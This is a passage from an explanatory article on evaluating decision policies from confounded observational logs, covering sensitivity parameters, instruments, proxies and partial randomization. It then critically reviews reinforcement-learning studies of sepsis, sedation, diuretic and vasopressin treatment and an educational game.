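An analyst can avoid choosing Γ by reporting the design sensitivity. With an unlimited log, the design sensitivity for the policy of always helping is 2.15. With 10,000 pupils, the policy passes the Hoeffding test that counts failures only up to a Γ of about 1.89. The school should report this second figure if it wants to account for sampling error.

*Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) treats such a number as a measure of resilience, since a larger number means that more hidden bias would be needed to overturn the finding. Readers can then apply their own judgment. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) offers a method that readers can apply to a published study, even one that didn't include a sensitivity analysis.

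But the design sensitivity depends only on the log, so it is 2.15 at both schools, even though the conclusion is right at only one. Whoever runs a safety test still has to decide whether the true Γ is below 2.15.

### Refuting a low Γ with a trial

A randomized trial can show that an assumed Γ is too small. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, compare a trial with a log as follows:

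1. Estimate the average effect of the treatment from the trial.
2. For a given Γ, calculate from the log the range of effects that the marginal sensitivity model allows for the same population.
3. Reject that Γ if the trial's estimate lies outside the range by more than sampling error can explain.
4. Start at Γ = 1 and increase it until the test no longer rejects. The first value that survives is a lower bound on the true Γ, with 95% confidence in large samples.

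In the tutoring example, help lowers the pass rate by 5 percentage points, and a very large trial would show this. At Γ = 2, the log is consistent only with effects between +3 and +48 points, so the trial rules out Γ = 2. The range first includes −5 at Γ = 2.41, so the trial shows that Γ is at least 2.41. The true value is 4, and the bound is lower because motivation doesn't fully determine who passes. De Bartolomeis and colleagues show that with unlimited data, the bound equals the true Γ if the hidden variable consists of the potential outcomes themselves, and equals 1 if the variable is unrelated to them.

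The method was applied to the Women's Health Initiative's data on hormone therapy. Later research traced much of the observational study's error to an overlooked variable, the time since a woman had started therapy. The table compares the design sensitivity of the observational finding with the lower bound from the trial.

| Outcome | Women included | Γ at which the finding fails | Lower bound on Γ from the trial |
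|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | Up to 20 years of earlier use | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Coronary heart disease | No earlier use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke | Up to 20 years of earlier use | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke | No earlier use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

A finding can't be trusted when the lower bound is above the design sensitivity, as it is in every row except heart disease among women with no earlier use. For stroke, the lower bound is still above the design sensitivity when earlier users are excluded, which agrees with experts who suspect further confounders. Treating a Γ of 1.2 as negligible is risky, since a smaller value was enough to undermine the findings.

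The test requires that the trial was properly randomized, that the log includes the kinds of people in the trial, and that people with the same record respond to treatment in the same way on average in both studies. If the last condition fails, a real difference between the populations can look like confounding. The test can also miss biases that cancel out on average, and it provides no information about people unlike those in the trial. A school can use the result to reject a Γ that is too small, but not to show that a larger one is large enough.

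### Negative controls

Without a trial, the school can check for hidden confounding with a negative control outcome, which is something the action couldn't have influenced but the suspected confounder would have. Suppose the school uses homework completed before the term began, and that 80% of motivated pupils and 40% of the others had done theirs. Because teachers favour motivated pupils, 72% of those who later got help had done it, compared with 48% of those who didn't. Help can't have caused that 24-point difference, so the two groups must have differed already.

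The school can't work out Γ from the size of the difference, because it doesn't know how closely homework tracks motivation. De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that tests of this kind detect confounding without measuring it, so with enough data they reject even studies in which it is negligible. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, because the hidden variable may affect exam results but not homework.

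### Near-random assignment to decision-makers

An instrument is a variable linked to the outcome only through the action. It can narrow the range of possible answers, and under stronger assumptions it can give a single answer. Assigning patients to whichever clinician is on duty creates something close to an instrument, if some clinicians treat more readily than others.

Suppose the first school assigns pupils at random to two teachers, one of whom helps 60% of their pupils while the other helps 40%. Help lowers every pupil's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, so 57% of the first teacher's pupils pass and 58% of the second's. The analyst can recover this effect without knowing Γ or what the teachers noticed, by dividing the difference in pass rates by the difference in the share of pupils helped: −0.01/0.20 = −0.05. If the first teacher helped the remaining 40% of their pupils too,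 the pass rate would be 0.57 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.55, which is the correct value of always helping.

This result requires that assignment is unrelated to motivation, that the teachers differ in how often they help, and that they differ in no other way that affects pupils' results. It also requires the effect to be the same for everyone. Researchers often assume instead that the more generous teacher would help every pupil whom the other would help, but the estimate then covers only the pupils whom the more generous teacher would help and the other would not.

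Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, calculate the cost when these assumptions fail. For a linear model, their formula amounts to

bias = (D + b × m) / h,

where D is the direct effect of the assignment on results, b the effect of the hidden variable on results, m the difference in the hidden variable between the two groups, and h the difference in how often they got help. If the more generous teacher also teaches slightly better, raising the pass rate by 2 points, the error is 0.02/0.20 = 0.10, and help appears to raise the pass rate by 5 points. If the teachers helped 52% and 48% of pupils, the same flaw would cause an error of 0.50. A weak instrument therefore magnifies small violations.

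Because of the term b × m, stronger hidden confounding increases the error from an imperfect instrument. Motivation raises the pass rate by 60 percentage points, so if the share of motivated pupils were only 2 percentage points higher for the more generous teacher, the error would be 0.60 × 0.02/0.20 = 0.06.

Huang and McCartan illustrate the problem with a study of state surveillance in Communist Poland. The study used the number of local priests secretly working with the security service as an instrument, because the Catholic Church assigned priests to parishes more or less at random. But the Church may have sent more resistant priests to important cities, and corrupt priests may have influenced their parishioners directly. Using the instrument, the estimated effect of a one standard deviation increase in surveillance was a 0.81 standard deviation fall in individual protest, compared with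 0.30 when adjusting for recorded variables. Both estimates were statistically significant, so the usual measures of sampling error don't show which assumption is wrong.

### Proxies for the hidden variable

Proximal inference uses two imperfect measurements of the confounder. One may be related to the action but must not affect the outcome. The other may be related to the outcome, but it must be unrelated to the action and the first measurement once the confounder is taken into account.

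In the tutoring example, homework from before the term can serve as the outcome proxy and sitting in the front row as the action proxy. Suppose 70% of motivated pupils sit in front, compared with 30% of the others, and the seat has no effect on results. Among helped pupils, those in front have a pass rate 16.3 points higher and a homework rate 10.9 points higher than the rest. Since both gaps reflect only motivation, a one-point gap in the homework rate corresponds to a 1.5-point gap in the pass rate.

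The helped pupils' homework rate was 72%, compared with 60% for all pupils. The analyst therefore lowers the helped pupils' pass rate of 0.73 by 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.18 and gets 0.55, the correct value. The register still doesn't contain motivation, but the analyst can use the two proxies together to work out how much it distorted the comparison.

The answer depends on the assumption about seats. If sitting in front directly raised the pass rate by 5 points, the method would estimate the value of always helping about 5 points too low. If seats also predicted motivation less well, with 55% of motivated pupils and 45% of the others in front, the estimate would be about 23 points too low. Huang and McCartan show that proximal inference allows the first proxy to be related to the confounder, but can still be biased if that proxy directly affects the outcome, as an instrumental variable estimate can.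 Proximal inference also requires a good outcome proxy, and a bad one also distorts the estimate more when hidden confounding is strong. In the Polish data, the proximal estimate was a fall of 0.63 standard deviations, between the other two estimates.

They suggest reporting, for each approach, the smallest violation of its assumptions that would overturn the result. This extends design sensitivity to instruments and proxies. It is especially useful for a safety test, because a narrow confidence interval around an instrumental-variable estimate provides no protection if the instrument is invalid.

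### Randomizing a small share of decisions

The least burdensome reliable remedy is to randomize some of the decisions. Suppose the school makes 5% of 10,000 decisions by coin toss and records which ones. About 250 of these 500 pupils get help, and their expected pass rate is 0.55 because the coin toss doesn't depend on motivation. Hoeffding's one-sided 95% margin is √(ln 20 / 500), or about 0.077, so the upper limit is typically 0.627, well below the misleading 0.73.

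The small experiment also rules out low values of Γ. If Γ were below about 1.76, the value of always helping would have to be above 0.627 given the log, ignoring the log's much smaller sampling error. The benchmark of 1.56 from the attendance column would therefore have been too low.

However, 250 pupils are too few to show whether always helping is better than current practice, because 0.575 lies within the margin. Distinguishing 0.55 from 0.575 with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 2,400 randomly helped pupils. The school could get them by randomizing 4,800 decisions at once, or 5% of decisions in each of about ten terms with similar pupils. The same data would include about 2,400 randomly unhelped pupils, typically just enough to certify the improvement from never helping.

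In this example, using the coin doesn't lower the expected number of passes. Help has the same effect on everyone, so helping a random half of the pupils gives a pass rate of 0.575, the same as the teachers achieve. If the teachers were good at picking the pupils who benefit most, replacing their judgment with the coin would lower the expected number of passes, but it would affect only 5% of decisions.

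For a policy lasting ten weeks, the school should randomize whole pupils rather than separate weekly decisions. If it randomized 5% of decisions each week, almost no pupil would have all ten decisions randomized. If it randomly assigns 250 pupils to follow the new policy for the whole term, their average return has a margin of 0.077 whatever the horizon, and the estimate needs no importance weights or Γ.

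Randomization is not always acceptable. The clearest case against it, given in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, is withholding a proven life-saving treatment for the sake of a trial. Randomization is easier to defend when informed people disagree about which action is better, when both actions are already normal practice, or when there isn't enough help for everyone and a lottery is a fair way to share it. In a hospital, randomization would normally also need ethical review, patients' consent and a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse.

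Clinicians can also exclude anyone they think clearly needs a particular treatment and randomize only the doubtful cases. This protects patients, but the results apply only to those cases. Evaluating a policy that changed the excluded patients' treatment would still depend on the confounded log.

### Using the logs in a new population

A school may also want to use logs from elsewhere, but its pupils may differ from those in the logs, and the logs may still be confounded. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines two logs, neither of which matches the new population by itself. The first must come from a place where results depend on the action and recorded circumstances in the same way as in the new population. The second must match the new population in the distribution of an additional recorded variable that affects results but isn't affected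 by the action.

Suppose the variable is whether a pupil has a quiet place to study. The first log, with valid instruments, shows that 70% of pupils with a quiet place and 40% of those without one would pass if always helped. In the second log, as in the new school, 30% of pupils have a quiet place. The estimated value of always helping at the new school is then 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.49. The method needs instruments for both the action and the additional variable, because hidden causes may influence either.

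In simulations of single decisions, the method's typical error in estimating the average reward of each action fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per log to 0.085 with 16,000. Each simpler method stopped improving at a much larger error:

| Method | Error that remained with more data |
|---|---|
| Both logs, no instruments | 0.30 |
| First log only, with instruments | 0.24 |
| Second log only, with instruments | 0.37 |
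| Both logs pooled, no adjustment | 0.31 |

In simulations with five decisions in a row, the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible policy fell from 0.119 with 1,000 trajectories per log to 0.005 with 32,000. Without instruments, the shortfall levelled off near 0.055. Weaker instruments again increased the shortfall. The researchers built the simulations to satisfy the method's assumptions, so the results show the effect of leaving out a step, but not how often real logs meet those assumptions.

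Even a perfect trial's average effect will be wrong for a new population if an unrecorded variable changes how well the treatment works and is more common in one population than the other. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) handles this with another sensitivity parameter, which limits how strongly the hidden variable changes the effect. In its simulations, before any allowance for sampling error, the resulting range never contained the true effect when the assumed limit was too low, and became valid once the limit exceeded the true strength.

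## What have these bounds shown on clinical and classroom records?

Researchers have tried off-policy evaluation on several large sets of hospital records, mostly from intensive care. These records don't include the clinicians' propensities, so each study had to estimate them or use a method that doesn't need them. Few studies report the lower bound that a safety test requires. Most list hidden confounding as a limitation but don't measure how much of it would overturn their result.

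### How much data the weights leave

Importance weighting can leave a large log with very little usable data. The effective sample size is roughly the number of trajectories, collected under the evaluation policy itself, that would give an equally precise estimate. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the standard formula

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

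The result ranges from 1, when one trajectory has all the weight, to n, when all n weights are equal. In the first tutoring example, where the new policy raised the chance of help from 0.2 to 0.8, 20 pupils each had a weight of 4 and 80 each had a weight of 0.25. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 325, so the 100 pupils count as about 31. Some researchers instead count the trajectories with a weight above zero, which always gives a number at least as large.

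A large effective sample size doesn't rule out confounding. The policy of always helping has an effective sample size of 5,000 out of 10,000 at both schools with identical logs, but the estimate is right at only one.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known clinical application is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that its estimated value was reliably higher than the clinicians', and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

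Three of the same researchers also co-wrote *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which warns about such evaluations. It didn't test the AI Clinician itself, but it used the same 25 kinds of action and four-hour steps. The data covered 19,275 sepsis patients, scored +100 for survival and −100 for death. The team split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and evaluating it on the rest.

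They compared four importance-sampling estimators. Two were doubly robust and two used no outcome model, and one in each pair divided by the total weight. The two that didn't divide by the total weight gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The other two gave believable values but varied too much to show clearly which policy was best.

The learned policy's apparent advantage under the doubly robust estimator disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues used the version without an outcome model. The doubly robust estimator relied on an outcome model that was far too optimistic. The model estimated values as high as 70, although saving every patient would give a value of about 51 with a 5% discount per step and an average stay of 13 steps.

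On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and those patients stayed about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for the whole group. Even an evaluation of a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action could use only 167 patients.

The learned policy also depended on the random starting point of the clustering, which grouped similar measurements to define a patient's situation. When the researchers repeated the clustering from different starting points in a test with 100 clusters, only about 26% of the new treatment recommendations agreed with the original ones.

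### Why never treating can look best

In the same study, the estimator without an outcome model ranked the policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others. For that policy, it gave nonzero weight only to patients who received neither treatment, and these patients were less ill than the rest.

This can happen even with correct propensities and no hidden confounding. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill. Clinicians treat half of them at random, and 95% survive either way. The other 20 are severely ill and all get treatment. Of these, 60% survive, but only 20% would survive without treatment. Never treating would therefore lower survival from 88% to 80%.

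| | Survival scores 1, death 0 | Survival scores 1, death −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Never treating, true value | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Never treating, ordinary importance sampling | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Never treating, dividing by total weight | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The log contains no untreated patients with severe illness, so with scores of 0 and 1 the ordinary estimate is too low, which is safe. Dividing by the total weight leaves these patients out, so the estimate describes only mild cases. If deaths have negative scores, even the ordinary estimate is too high, because the missing deaths do not lower it.

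Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, give the same warning about a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment, so almost no logged deaths would count against the policy. The main exception is when a family decides to stop extraordinary measures, and the researchers' data didn't include those decisions.

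Sun and Tang found a related pattern using a nearest-neighbour model of clinicians' choices for 18,377 intensive-care stays. Estimated survival was close to 100% for policies with a small effective sample size and fell as the effective sample size grew. They chose policies that did well on both measures and evaluated them on separate test patients. The whole 95% interval was above the clinicians' survival rate of 94.09% in only three of 32 evaluations, and the lowest of those three lower limits was 94.12%.

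### A 95% lower bound for corticosteroids

In *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023) applied high-confidence off-policy evaluation to clinicians' decisions in 3,051 intensive-care admissions for sepsis in Amsterdam. Each day, the learned policy either withheld corticosteroids or chose one of four dose ranges. After 200 rounds of training, the 95% lower bound on its average reward was above the clinicians' average reward. The article shows this bound on a graph but doesn't give its numerical value.

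The 95% guarantee would need several assumptions that are doubtful here:

- **The clinicians' probabilities are correct.** The article doesn't say where the probabilities in the bound came from. The researchers did build a model to predict clinicians' choices, but they describe using it to compare which variables mattered to clinicians and to the algorithm.
- **The records contain every reason for treatment that also affects survival.** Anonymization removed the clinical notes, so the researchers couldn't tell when doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment.
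- **The data in the bound played no part in choosing the policy.** The researchers used the bound to select the best version of their model, so the final bound would have to come from untouched data.
- **Admissions are independent.** Some patients appear more than once, since the 3,051 admissions came from 2,946 people.

Overlap was probably poor too. The policy agreed with clinicians on 59% of days in the test data, and the average admission lasted just over nine days. If agreement were independent from day to day, the policy would match clinicians throughout only about 0.7% of admissions of that length, or about four of the 610 admissions that the researchers reserved for evaluation.

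The learned policy withheld corticosteroids on 62% of days, compared with 52% for clinicians. Bologheanu and colleagues had expected a bias toward withholding them, because doctors gave the drugs to sicker patients.

### Two evaluations that disagreed

*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a policy that chose the dose of dexmedetomidine, a sedative, every six hours. The researchers learned the policy from 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul, evaluated it on patients held out in turn, and then tested it on 274 admissions in Salzburg. A stay without delirium scored 1, and a stay with delirium scored −1.

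One method was fitted-Q evaluation, which uses the Bellman equation to predict each policy's value and needs no propensities. The other was weighted importance sampling. The table gives both sets of estimates, with 95% intervals.

| Policy | Fitted-Q, Seoul | Importance sampling, Seoul | Fitted-Q, Salzburg | Importance sampling, Salzburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 0.186 (0.139 to 0.236) | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) |
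| Clinicians | −0.051 (−0.077 to −0.025) | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) | −0.436 (−0.474 to −0.402) | −0.251 (−0.355 to −0.139) |
| Random dosing | 0.137 (0.122 to 0.151) | −0.111 (−0.420 to −0.027) | −0.539 (−0.583 to −0.499) | −0.226 (−0.765 to −0.024) |

In Seoul, the learned policy looks much better than the clinicians by one method and much worse by the other. The importance-sampling estimate has an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531, so by the usual formula a single admission has at least 30% of the total weight. The researchers gave the recommended dose a probability of 0.99 and divided the remaining 0.01 among all the others. If clinicians gave a different dose even once during an admission, that admission lost almost all its weight, and the average admission included 17 dosing decisions.

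The upper limit of 1.222 is also higher than any score a patient could get. An ordinary weighted average can't exceed the highest score in the data, so the researchers may have normalized the weights separately at each time step.

Fitted-Q evaluation gives a narrow interval, but its estimate for the clinicians' own policy disagrees with the log. That policy produced the log, so its value should be close to the average logged score. In Seoul, 68% of admissions had no delirium, so with a 1% discount per step, the average score should be between about 0.25 and 0.30 if each case of delirium counts once. Importance sampling estimates the policy's value at 0.283, while fitted-Q evaluation estimates it at −0.051, an error equal to about three quarters of the learned policy's apparent advantage.

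The researchers repeated the Seoul analysis on five separate test groups. The fitted-Q estimate for clinicians ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while the importance sampling estimate stayed between 0.270 and 0.292. The narrow fitted-Q intervals evidently leave out most of the error in the fitted model. Fitted-Q also gave random dosing a higher value than the clinicians' dosing in Seoul.

Lee and colleagues estimated clinicians' propensities using logistic regression with six chosen confounders: age, sex, body mass index, kidney support, mechanical ventilation and shock. But their own analysis found that heart rate, temperature, oxygen settings and use of another sedative also helped predict the doses clinicians gave. Patients who developed delirium had received higher doses on average, and the learned policy recommended lower doses. However, low doses would look protective in the log if doctors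 gave more sedative to agitated patients who were already at risk. The researchers acknowledge that unobserved confounders could bias both methods and call for larger evaluations before any prospective study.

### Staying close to clinicians

A policy that seldom departs from current practice is easier to evaluate. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) learned such a policy for deciding each day whether hospital patients should get a drug that removes excess fluid. They learned it from 29,765 hospitalizations and tested it on 6,805 from the following year.

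One study grouped patient records into 60 states and estimated the clinicians' propensity as the share of patients treated in each state. In 36 states, whether to treat seemed to make little difference, so the policy left the choice to clinicians. It recommended what most clinicians already did in 22 others and went against the majority in only two.

The effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805, and the estimated mortality rate fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% interval for the reduction was −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points. Among the 2,152 hospitalizations that included either of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550. When the researchers removed the option of leaving decisions to clinicians, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data.

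The study checked its behavior model by estimating mortality under the clinicians' own policy. The estimate matched the observed rate of 6.2%, but this is weak evidence that the propensities were right. The reported effective sample size was 6,805 out of 6,805, so every weight was equal and the estimate had to match the observed average. Comparing predicted and actual treatment rates in each state among the later patients would have been a more informative test.

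The researchers also confirmed that the estimated propensities followed expected clinical patterns, such as more frequent treatment for older patients. They chose the recorded variables with a clinician's help, but they didn't calculate how much hidden confounding would overturn the result.

A rough calculation for the disputed states treats each hospitalization as one decision. Clinicians gave diuretics about 35% of the time in those states. Under the marginal sensitivity model, the new policy's estimated mortality of 2.2% could rise to 3.8% at a Γ of about 2.1, which would eliminate the benefit. If the estimate were instead 3.45%, the upper end of its 95% interval, a Γ of about 1.2 would be enough. Several confounded decisions in a row could overturn the result at even lower values.

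### Vasopressin and the strength of a confounder

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how sensitive its results were to confounding. The study's policy recommended each hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine, another drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on another 628 there and 10,217 elsewhere in the United States. In the external data, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%.

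Weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's average reward to be 31 points higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The reward also included measures such as blood pressure and drug dose, so this difference isn't a direct estimate of lives saved. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, report that a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added one. They warn that many small rewards could outweigh the penalty for a death. If the 31-point difference is on the same scale, the penalty for deaths can't account for all of it.

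A separate analysis compared patients whose treatment agreed with the policy with those whose treatment didn't, adjusting for recorded variables. The odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when treatment agreed. To see how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain this, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

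When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, which here is √0.81 = 0.90. Because this ratio is below 1, it must be inverted to 1.11 before applying the formula, which then gives 1.46, the value Murray and colleagues discuss. A hidden variable associated with both treatment and death by risk ratios of 1.46 could explain the whole result. The same calculation gives about 1.27 for 0.91, the upper end of the odds ratio's 95% interval.

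The data left out plausible hidden confounders, such as the source of infection and how soon doctors brought it under control. Murray and colleagues also name timely antibiotics. The E-value applies only to the comparison of agreement, not to the 31-point difference from importance sampling.

As further checks, the study added hospital-level variables and ran negative controls, such as testing for an effect on whether patients died in odd- or even-numbered time blocks.

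### Agreement as evidence

A simpler kind of evidence compares outcomes when clinicians happened to follow a policy with outcomes when they didn't. In the corticosteroid study, mortality was 22.4% on days when clinicians and the policy agreed and 28.3% on other days. But the study also reports that mortality on days of agreement was 33.0% when the policy recommended the drug and 25.9% when it withheld it. These results are hard to reconcile, because the overall rate for days of agreement would have to fall between 25.9% and 33.0% if the calculations use the same days.

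Gottesman and colleagues showed that plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended can be misleading. Mortality was lowest when the two doses matched for their learned policy, but the pattern was similar for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients received larger doses, and the way the researchers had grouped doses made most recommendations close to zero.

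Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, report a similar comparison for herbal treatment of a bowel disease. Patients were in remission at the next visit 70.0% of the time when their treatment matched the learned policy and 59.6% of the time when it didn't. They acknowledge that better-managed patients may simply have been more likely to get matching treatment.

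Their main evaluation used a reward model without propensities. It gave 0.552 for the learned policy and 0.063 for clinicians, but always using the most intensive treatment scored highest, at 0.864. The learned policy avoided that choice because the researchers subtracted a penalty for unnecessary treatment. They note that doctors intensified treatment more often for sicker patients, which confounds the observed rewards.

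### Tests on new patients

None of these hospital studies reports outcomes from patients treated under its learned policy. Lee and colleagues planned a prospective study comparing the dexmedetomidine recommendations with clinicians' decisions. The vasopressin team plans to use its model in real clinical settings, according to the trade publication HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the vasopressin study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

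The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial of a closely related question. Under its two strategies, hospitals start vasopressin when other blood-pressure drugs reach a dose equivalent to either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The learned policy typically started vasopressin at 0.20 and clinicians at 0.37. The trial can therefore test whether starting earlier helps, but not whether the policy chooses the right moment for each patient.

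Murray and colleagues cite a combined risk ratio for death of 0.95 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04) from earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. That interval includes the ratio of about 0.90 from the learned policy's agreement analysis, but it also includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trials give some reason for caution.

### Software that randomizes its own choices

Educational software can avoid the main problems with these hospital records. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used data from a game that chose its teaching material at random. The propensities were therefore known, and a player's unrecorded motivation couldn't have influenced which material they were given.

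The researchers used importance sampling to compare possible policies, then tried the best ones on 2,000 new students. The learned policy did better than both random choices and a sequence designed by experts, improving the study's measure of achievement by 32%. This test on new students needed no estimate of hidden confounding.

Long horizons widen the bounds even when actions are randomized. A popular game can offset this with data from many thousands of players, but a single school can't collect data on that many students.

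A teacher's records might have a much larger effective sample size than the game's, because teachers already make many of the choices that a sensible new policy would recommend. But the teacher's propensities have to be estimated and hidden confounding may be present, so the game's data could support a valid bound when the teacher's records could not.
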